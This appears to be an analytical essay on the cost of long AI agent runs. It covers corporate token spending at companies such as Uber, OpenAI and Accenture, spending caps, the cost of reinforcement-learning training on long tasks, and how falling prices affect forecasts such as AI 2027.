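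*My picture of the present in AI* similarly argues that if results are easy and cheap to verify, agents can often do work that would take the best human experts many months, and sometimes years, for much less than the human cost. Even then, the agents need a somewhat specialized harness and a lot of inference.

Work that passes every test can still be poor. The Fermat proof is correct but not yet in a form that the Mathlib library would accept, so anyone who wanted to maintain it there would have to pay for further editing. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally checked. An undetected bug costs little in a research compiler, but it could cost a bank more than the whole project.

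Selective publication also makes the record look better, because companies and programmers have more reason to write about a compiler that works than about one they abandoned after a week. Suppose five teams each spend $20,000 on a compiler, one succeeds, and only that team publishes. The published cost is $20,000, but a new customer with the same chance of success should expect to spend $100,000 to get one that works. If an engineer would need six months to write the compiler, the expected cost rises from 16% of the engineer's pay for that time to 80%, excluding setup and review. MirrorCode is the main exception, because Epoch AI ran the same set of tasks on every model and published the failures too.

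## Why some companies spend more on agents than on salaries

One person can run many agents at once, so a company can spend more on agents than on its staff even if each run is cheap. Several large bills became public in 2026, and *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reported that some companies were paying more for agents than they would pay human employees. But these bills don't show how much each piece of work cost.

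### Three large bills

In April, Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, told Axios that on his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond'* points out that he could have meant the total cost or the cost per worker. Catanzaro also didn't say how much of the compute went to agents. A deep learning team trains models, and the processors it uses for training don't replace anyone's labor. Nvidia sells those processors, so it benefits if other companies see such bills as normal.

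The same month, The Information reported that Uber had used up its AI budget for the year, mainly on Anthropic's Claude Code. Uber had forecast badly, but the bill was still far below its payroll for engineers. According to Orosa, in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over*, about 5,000 engineers had the tool and heavy users spent $2,000 a month. A median US developer costs about $16,500 a month with benefits, so heavy use added about 12% to the cost of employing one. If all 5,000 had spent that much for a year, the total would have been $120 million, or 3.5% of Uber's research and development spending in 2025.

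The largest published figures come from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization used more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median had been $162 in July, according to 凤凰网's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the October median at $2,400 and the 90th percentile at $23,000. The October median equals the cost of a $300-an-hour specialist for an eight-hour day, and the 90th percentile comes to about $6 million over 260 working days.

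These figures use list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay. But when processors are scarce, OpenAI can't sell the tokens its researchers use, so the list price may be a fair measure of what it gives up.

### What an agent-workday is

OpenAI also reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, totaled across all agents, so 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours, or slightly more than one agent per researcher running day and night. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the average in OpenAI's November update was 5.7, or nearly two agents per researcher running day and night.

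The August figure measures how long agents run, so an agent that runs all night on the wrong problem adds as much to it as one that solves the right one. Fortune (2026) misread it as "more than three days of research output" for each day that a researcher works, and *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) warns that it can sound like three additional researchers. In October, OpenAI's agents working without help completed only 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. But agents often work faster than people, so an hour of running time can also be worth more than an hour of a person's work.

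The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz likens the agents to a second and third shift in a factory, where half the output is scrapped and engineers spend the morning fixing the night's mistakes.

OpenAI's figures also give a rough minimum price for an hour of running time. If a tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 a day and the next 40% use at least $2,400, the average is at least $3,260 a day per researcher. Dividing that by 45.6 hours (5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays) gives at least $71 an hour. The 10,000-step run priced earlier costs about $2 to $5 an hour on OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. OpenAI's agents must take steps much more often than the agent in that example, carry longer histories or write more at each step. A customer who runs agents the way OpenAI does would spend far more than the example suggests.

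An hour of agent running time also seems to be getting more expensive. From mid-August to October, the value of the median researcher's use quadrupled, while average running time rose by only about 84%. OpenAI says this may be partly due to more expensive models and changes to the harness.

### A bill twice the size of the payroll

Suppose ten developers cost $2 million a year and used to finish 100 software features a year, at a cost of $20,000 per feature. They now spend $4 million a year on tokens, twice the payroll, and still finish 100 features a year themselves.

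| Features the agents finish | Cost per feature from the agents | Average cost of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 200 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 400 | $10,000 | $12,000 |

The bill is the same in every row, so the agents are cheaper labor than the developers only if they finish more than 200 features, twice the team's former output. Supervision raises that threshold. If it takes half of the developers' time, they finish only 50 features themselves, and the agents have to finish 250 to bring the average back to $20,000 per feature.

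If a company spends k times its payroll on tokens, its total output has to exceed 1 + k times the former level for the spending to pay off. For Uber's heavy users, k was about 0.12, so a 12% rise in output would have paid for the tokens. For an OpenAI researcher who costs $300 an hour and uses $23,000 of tokens a day, output would have to rise more than tenfold at list prices.

The extra features also have to be worth more than they cost. A company usually builds the most valuable features first, so the 300th may be worth much less than $20,000, and building it for $15,000 may still lose money.

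### Why output is hard to measure

Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that the company couldn't connect its use of Claude Code to, say, 25% more useful features for customers (Rogelberg 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). Without a direct link, he told a podcast, the costs become "harder to justify", The Information reported. But Uber needed a gain of only about 12% from its heavy users to justify the cost. A software company could easily miss a gain that small, since its projects differ from one quarter to the next.

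OpenAI has much more detailed data but a similar problem. Grendel1209 (2026) compared three charts from OpenAI's November report in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Researchers' token use had grown by about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor had grown about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

Counting lines of code probably overstates the gain, because agents can write long programs where short ones would do. Counting experiments may understate it, because researchers may be running better experiments or may lack the processors to run more. OpenAI says that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do will increasingly limit progress.

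OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer to this hypothetical question was 40% of their team's headcount. Suppose a team of ten gives up four people, and the other six each use $2,400 worth of tokens a day. At list prices, the smaller team is cheaper than the original only if a researcher costs more than $3,600 a day, or about $940,000 a year.

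### How usage contests encourage waste

Early in 2026, many companies pushed employees to use as much AI as possible. Uber's internal leaderboards ranked software engineers by how much AI they used, and Meta made AI use part of performance reviews. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary, which would also increase demand for Nvidia's processors. Landymore reports that some heavy users' monthly bills passed $150,000.

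Ranking employees by token use rewards them for running up usage, whether or not the work is useful. Workers call this "tokenmaxxing". An engineer who fixes a bug with one short request ranks below a colleague whose agent spends all night reading the whole codebase and finds nothing. A company that rewards token use also can no longer take high usage as a sign that employees find agents useful.

凤凰网 reports that by the summer, companies including Meta and Amazon were pulling back because the productivity gains might not justify the cost. Falling token prices hadn't solved the problem. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the cost of tokens halved in the year from December 2024 while the number consumed grew by 450%. Those figures imply that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

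### How buyers responded

Uber limited employees' token spending on coding agents to $1,500 a month, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* (2026). It made several technical changes as well, which Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) describes:

- Software sends each task to the model with the best balance of cost and ability, and smaller tasks go to cheaper models.
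- Interactive sessions stop at 400,000 tokens, even if the model can handle a million.
- Engineers see the running cost of a session on their screens.
- The cache keeps input for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave a session idle for longer than that.

Uber's total AI spending has been stable since April, although its engineers sent 9.4 times as many requests a week in August as in February. The cost of 1,000 requests to the same model fell by nearly 34% from its peak in April. Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, attributed the savings to engineering and said that Uber hadn't restricted access, which seems to conflict with the $1,500 cap. The bill is still large. If Uber used up a year's budget in four months and kept spending at that rate, it would spend three times the budget by the end of December.

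Cost per request is also a poor measure of value, because it falls whenever engineers split the same work into smaller requests. Cost per accepted result is better. Suppose a company makes 100 attempts, each of which costs $10 in tokens and $20 in review, and accepts 40 of the results. Each accepted result then costs $75. A model that halved the token cost but produced only 30 acceptable results would raise that to about $83.

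The consulting firm Accenture chose a much lower threshold. Since October 1, it has paid centrally for up to $29 of Claude use per person each month, and projects have to pay for anything above that, according to an internal announcement obtained by the news site 404 Media and cited in *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026). Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. Accenture denies that it has put a firm limit on access, but the rule means that any long agent run needs a project that will pay for it.

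Reviewing requests to spend more also costs money. Some parts of Accenture receive hundreds of requests a day to lift individual spending limits. If managers who cost $95 an hour spend ten minutes on each of 300 requests, the company pays about $4,750 a day for these reviews.

### The argument over caps

A cap limits spending on runs that get stuck, and it makes people choose which work is worth the money. The executives who want limits have to defend their budgets. Accenture has a particular reason to favor limits, since more than 65% of its bookings are fixed-price contracts, on which every extra token reduces its profit.

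Yet Accenture publicly advises other companies against blanket cuts. It found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for most of the bill in nearly every deployment it examined. A uniform cap restricts those few users whether they are wasting tokens or doing the company's most valuable work, and it barely affects anyone else. Reviewing the most expensive workflows one by one would show which are wasteful and which are valuable.

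Cohen, who runs a firm called AI Economics, and Joe Mohen, chairman of Neocortex Robotics, oppose rationing altogether. They argue that a company can recover from a quarter of overspending but not from falling behind its competitors. In their main example, an agency quoted $60,000 for a website, and three employees with no experience built a better one in three days for a few hundred dollars in tokens. Including the employees' time, about $6,800 at $95 an hour, the saving is still nearly 90%. But the tokens would fit well within Uber's monthly cap of $1,500, so the example is a weak argument against that cap, though a good one against Accenture's $29.

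Companies that sell tokens have an interest in this dispute. OpenAI repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay arguing that better models make more work worth paying for. One of its investors, however, told Axios that worries about cost could help OpenAI, because the investor believes Codex uses tokens more efficiently than Claude Code.

### Whether companies cut long runs first

No company has published figures showing that it cut long runs before short ones, but a monthly cap would tend to have that effect. Uber's $1,500 would pay for two of the 10,000-step runs on Claude Fable 5.2. The C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote would have used up more than a year of one engineer's allowance. Accenture's $29 would pay for about 430 steps, or 14 hours at one step every two minutes.

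Demand for longer tasks was growing before most of the cuts. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reported that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. OpenAI employed or paid everyone who wrote the paper. Individual users don't face a company's spending cap, but Uber's engineers do. They run more than 30,000 agent tasks a day, about six for each of the 5,000 engineers, so most are probably short. Uber would have to publish how long its runs lasted before and after the cap to show whether the cap changed that.

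## Whether cost deters developers from building agents for longer tasks

If long runs cost too much to sell, developers might stop trying to make agents that can do longer tasks. The argument has four premises:

1. When agents first become able to do a very long task, a run costs more than paying a person.
2. Customers therefore avoid such runs.
3. Developers build what customers pay for.
4. Training agents on long tasks is itself expensive, so developers need the revenue.

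If all four hold, the length of tasks that agents can do should grow more slowly.

### The price of the first long runs

The first premise is false for much of the work that a program can check. Claude's rebuild of gotree cost at most 2.6% of an engineer's pay for the same job. Moore (2026), in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, describes a more ordinary project at the software company Asana, whose tests depended on a library that was no longer actively maintained. Asana had estimated that a team would need at least five years and about $6 million to replace it. Up to four agents finished the job in two weeks for about $12,000, while an engineer checked on them twice a day and reviewed every change.

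Moore puts the total engineering effort at a week and a half. If that was one person's time, it cost about $7,200 at $120 an hour, and the whole project cost 0.3% of the team's estimated cost. The story comes from OpenAI, which sells the agents, and nobody tested the five-year estimate. But even if the estimate was 50 times too high, the agents and the engineer together cost 16% as much as the team would have.

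The premise has more support in office work done through a screen, where one attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 38% of a person's pay and usually failed. It may also hold for systems that don't exist yet. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when AI would match the best engineers at a leading AI company. Jurkovic guessed that the first such systems would have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper to cost less per hour of work than a human engineer, but also thought developers might hold operating costs down enough to avoid this problem.

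### Whether customers stay away

Customers complain about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calling corporate concern over AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". It also cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

Customers kept buying despite the cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz considers that disappointing for Anthropic and mainly blames its models for comparing less well with rivals' models. Revenue doesn't show how long the runs were, though, so customers could be buying more short runs while avoiding long ones.

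In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expects further progress to require much more inference for each request. In his replies to comments, he doubts that customers will pay for the extra inference. Many consumers pay roughly $1 a day for AI. Ord can imagine them paying $10, or perhaps $30 if AI became as important to them as a car, but not $1,000. He thinks some industrial customers might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much per request, but he is skeptical of that too.

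One commenter answered that people will pay much more for longer, more complex tasks. That seems right for the tasks at issue here. Ord is thinking of the same number of requests to a somewhat more intelligent system, but a longer task also replaces more wages, so a customer can pay more for it and still save the same percentage. A reader in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* doubts that a task's value is proportional to its length and suggests that it could grow faster. The reader had no data, but a half-finished payment system, for example, is worth much less than half as much as a working one.

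### What a developer earns from a long run

Whether a developer profits from long runs depends on how it charges for them. PitchBook (2026) estimates Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter, so each $1 of revenue cost it about 56 cents to deliver. At that margin, a 10,000-step run priced at $678 on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost Anthropic about $380 and leave it $298. A customer who pays by the token and needs two attempts brings in twice as much. Developers that bill by the token therefore profit from long runs, including failed ones, as long as the customer keeps paying.

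Flat subscriptions have the opposite effect. If someone on a $20 monthly plan could complete the same run, Anthropic would lose about $360. A developer that earns most of its money from subscriptions has good reason to limit long runs or make them use fewer tokens. The 44% margin is an average over the whole business, so the figures for a long run could be quite different.

When computing power is scarce, each run also has an opportunity cost, because the same chips could serve someone else. If another customer would pay $678 for them, a subscriber's run costs Anthropic $678 in lost sales, not $380. A long run billed by usage is no worse than a short one if it earns as much per hour of chip time. But long histories take up memory, so a developer that charges too little for cached input may earn more from short requests.

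The incentive reverses if a developer has more computing power than it can sell. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes access to computing power as essential to the company's success. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic has to pay for the computing power it has committed to even if demand slows, while its customers can leave at any time. An idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one, so a developer with spare chips would want customers to run agents for weeks, even at a discount.

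Moore reports that in one week of August 2026, Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic all extended how long their coding agents can run unattended. Cursor, a coding tool, added a command that makes an agent keep working until it meets a goal. Its agents can also wait for an event, such as a message from a colleague, and then resume work. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent with a paused goal now checks in by itself after 30 minutes. These features increase the elapsed time of a run, but not necessarily the length of the task. Still, developers would have little reason to add them if they expected customers to avoid long runs.

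### When a run is worth more than a wage

Some customers would buy a long agent run even if it cost more than a person. Suppose a product will earn $200,000 a month once it is finished. A developer paid $120 an hour would take six months to build it and cost about $125,000, while an agent would take two weeks. Finishing five and a half months earlier brings in an extra $1.1 million, so the company could spend almost ten times the developer's wages on the agent and still make more than it would by hiring the developer. The calculation assumes that hiring more people wouldn't speed up the work, which is often true of tasks whose steps depend on each other.

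AI developers have another reason to pay more for an agent than for a person, because they use agents to do AI research. Mowshowitz says the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. One percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $168 million, which would pay for more than 8,700 month-long tasks at $120 an hour. If agents for long tasks helped Anthropic release a better model a little sooner, the extra revenue could easily outweigh the cost of each task.

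This considerably weakens the third premise. A company that wants such agents for its own research would build them even if no customer could afford them, although outside revenue still helps pay for the chips.

### What it costs to train on long runs

Developers train agents mainly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from its own attempts. Several copies of the model attempt the same task, and a program or another model scores the results. Training then makes the actions in attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and those in below-average attempts less likely.

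A group teaches the model nothing if every attempt gets the same score. When attempts simply pass or fail, and each passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both results is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model completes a task 3% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 39% chance of including at least one success, and a group of 64 has an 86% chance. Tasks at the limit of an agent's ability therefore need many attempts.

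If each attempt costs $250, about what the gotree run cost, then 64 attempts cost $16,000 per task, and going through 1,000 such tasks once costs $16 million at list prices. The table repeats the calculation with the costs of two longer runs. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on computing for research and development in a year (Denain and Wu, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026). Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, which includes the cost of serving customers (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

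| Cost of one attempt | 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks | Share of MiniMax's yearly research computing | Share of Anthropic's half-year computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 (gotree) | $16 million | 11% | 0.2% |
| $2,600 (19-day MirrorCode run) | $166 million | 118% | 1.9% |
| $20,000 (C compiler) | $1.28 billion | about 900% | 14% |

Anthropic spends $16 million on computing in about eight hours. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Denain and Wu attribute only about $500 million of that to the final training of the models it released. The expense in the first row is therefore no obstacle for the largest developers, but the expense in the third row would be a serious commitment even for them. Smaller companies may have to wait for larger developers to build these agents and then copy them. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges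 from Claude to train its own models.

A laboratory pays less than list price for its own attempts. At Anthropic's estimated margin, the $16 million would fall to about $9 million. Training attempts also don't have to be fast, so the laboratory can run thousands at once and keep its chips fully occupied. It can save more by abandoning attempts the model won't learn from. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a group partway through if its attempts all seem likely to get the same score. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) restarts failed attempts from the point where they went wrong. In its longest tasks, the retries took 22% as much generation time as the original attempts. Those tasks averaged about 33 turns, however, so the method remains unproven on runs of thousands of steps.

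Training an agent on short attempts can be cheap. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained an agent on 259,200 attempts of about 42 turns each, using roughly 2,690 GPU-hours (GPUs are the processors usually used to train AI models). At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training would cost about $6,700, or less than 3 cents per attempt.

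Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives the costs of a much larger model. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts apiece, and the attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning for the Pro version cost $2.6 million, or about $3.50 per attempt if training lasted the 30 steps in Xiaomi's timeline. Generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the model 43.5% and grading 12.7%. If the same shares held for the $250 attempts, the laboratory would spend about $20 million in total, including the $9 million for generating them. The other costs of training would then exceed the laboratory's savings from its discount on inference.

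A training run with one pass through 1,000 tasks is also small. Xiaomi's 30 training steps would have gone through about 47,000 tasks, counting repeats. Making 16 attempts at each of those tasks, at $250 per attempt, would cost $188 million at list prices.

### Time and grading

Time may restrict this training more than money does. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that generating attempts takes roughly 70% to more than 90% of the time in each step when the update has to wait for all of them. Thirty updates would take at least two and a half weeks if every attempt took 14 hours, as gotree did, and more than a year and a half if every attempt took 19 days.

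Xiaomi avoids much of the wait by updating the model once enough attempts have finished, pausing the others and resuming them with the new version. It limits each attempt to spanning roughly four updates. With that limit, 30 updates with 19-day attempts would still take almost five months, in which time a leading developer could release several new models.

Grading is expensive when people have to do it. Reviewing a month-long project at a review share of 20% takes 32 hours, or $3,840 at $120 an hour. Reviewing 64 attempts at each of 1,000 projects would cost about $246 million, 15 times as much as running the attempts at $250 each. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train on long tasks that a program or another model can grade. Preparing such tasks is expensive too. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than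 $1 billion over the following year on environments for this training.

The fourth premise also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an agent has to train on tasks as long as those it will do. Claude's C compiler took two weeks, but the agents worked in nearly 2,000 sessions that averaged less than three hours each. A model that has learned to do a few hours' work and leave good notes might manage a month-long project with the right harness. Lifland and Jurkovic think skill on long tasks might carry over easily to longer ones, which would make each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last. If it doesn't, developers will have to pay for training runs like those in the lower rows of the table.

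### Diminishing returns to reinforcement learning

Ord argues that this kind of training will soon become too expensive to expand. His argument rests largely on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics test, using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much computing for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times as much RL. Likewise, a tenfold increase in RL is worth about as much as a threefold increase in inference.

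Scaling up RL was still cheap at first because developers used so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), ten times as much RL adds only 10%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other developers were close. He predicted one more jump from RL before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

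This could affect long tasks in particular, because a longer run gives the model less information per token if it gets only a single pass or fail at the end. A commenter on Ord's essay agreed that this makes RL scale worse, but guessed that the penalty was much smaller than Ord estimated. Partial scores also help, since an agent that rebuilds gotree could learn from the results of 2,001 tests instead of a single pass or fail.

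In early 2026, a forum post called *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of spending on computing. Horizons had been doubling about every 3.5 months, and the post expected them to return to the pre-2024 pace of doubling every seven months. One commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, because horizons measured at an 80% success rate had returned to their earlier trend after o3.

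The forecast slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when the most recent figures based on METR's tests put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR was using a new set of tasks by then, and the forecast has another year to run, so the slowdown could still happen.

Ord's numbers are also open to doubt. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI's charts have few data points and no figures on the horizontal axis. Better algorithms can also change how much performance improves with more computing. In one comparison, a newer training method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computing as a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was such a small part of the budget. SemiAnalysis credits RL with 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models, from o1 to GPT-5, all built on the same pre-trained model. Ord could accept that, since he thinks those gains came while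 RL was still cheap.

Xiaomi's results fit both views. As spending on RL grew to $2.6 million, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Token use generally rose with scores, as Ord would expect, even though Xiaomi penalized unnecessarily long solutions. But RL was probably still cheap relative to pre-training, which cost very roughly $17 million by Denain and Wu's method with mid-range assumptions. At that cost, ten times as much RL would multiply their combined cost by about 2.2, compared with 5.5 if the two had cost the same.

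Leading developers can pay for further increases for a while. Epoch AI found in May that these developers use only part of the world's AI computing power, so they can expand faster than the total supply by taking a larger share. Within a few years they may use so much of it that their growth depends on how many chips the world can make, which would make Ord's limit much harder to avoid.

### How falling prices turn a barrier into a delay

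Even if a long run costs more than a person when agents can first do the task, it may not stay that way. If the price of a given capability falls steadily, the wait until the run costs no more than the person is

delay in years = log(full cost ratio) ÷ log(annual price fall)

Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a person would charge a third of the original price, the AI matches that price in just under six months.

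| Full cost ratio at first | Prices fall 3× a year | 5× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 25 | 17 | 12 |
| 30 | 37 | 25 | 18 |
| 100 | 50 | 34 | 24 |

Recent estimates of the price trend mostly fall in the last two columns. The first column is close to the rate the MIT researchers attributed to better algorithms alone, so it shows what might happen if chips stopped getting cheaper. Epoch AI warns that the price decline could slow. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, and below some size a model may be unable to do general agent work.

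The formula fails when human labor makes up much of the cost, because people's time doesn't get cheaper as fast as inference. Suppose a run costs three times as much as a person, with inference costing 2.2 times as much and human checking 0.8 times. To break even, the inference cost has to fall from 2.2 to 0.2, a factor of 11. At a tenfold annual decline, that takes a little over 12 months, instead of the six the formula gives. If checking alone costs more than the person, the agent's horizon is below the verification floor, and the run can't break even however far token prices fall.

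A delay doesn't necessarily slow the growth of affordable task lengths. If every new task length starts out three times too expensive, affordable agents stay six months behind the most capable ones, but both improve at the same pace. Growth slows only if the starting ratio rises as tasks get longer. If it is multiplied by g each time the horizon doubles, the affordable horizon doubles every

horizon doubling time + log(g) ÷ log(annual price fall)

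with both terms in years. Take a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months and prices that fall tenfold a year. If the cost ratio rises by 20% with each doubling, the affordable horizon doubles every 4.6 months. If the cost ratio doubles each time, as it would for an agent that resends its full history, the affordable horizon doubles every 7.2 months. That would halve the pace of growth, which is a large effect, but it applies only once long runs actually cost more than people.

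### Cost in the AI 2027 forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, part of the widely read AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, treats cost as a delay of this kind. It predicts the arrival of a "superhuman coder". The forecast counts agents as superhuman coders only if a company can run 30 times as many of them as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

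One of their two methods starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds up the time needed to close each remaining gap. An early milestone is an agent that can do month-long software tasks with 80% reliability, at the same cost and speed as a person. Agents then have to handle larger codebases, vaguer instructions and several projects at once. The last gap listed is going from human to superhuman levels of cost and speed.

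| Forecaster | Median time to close the cost and speed gap | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 months | 1 to 48 months |
| Jurkovic | 6 months | 1 to 36 months |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting group | 13.5 months | 4.5 to 36 months |

The forecasters based their estimates largely on past price declines. FutureSearch calculated that a 30-fold fall would take about 10.5 months if prices dropped 50-fold a year, which agrees with the delay formula. It allowed extra time because cheaper agents might not be fast enough. Lifland thought a 30-fold fall could take from about four months to a year and a half, depending on which trend continued.

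Their other method extrapolates METR's time horizons, counting a success only if the agent is at least as fast and cheap as a person. It allows just four months for cost and speed, because the agents in METR's tests were already about 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average. In the gap-by-gap method, cost and speed make up about a sixth of the sum of Lifland's median estimates. Lifland expected agents to need much longer, 18 months, before they could do month-long tasks at all.
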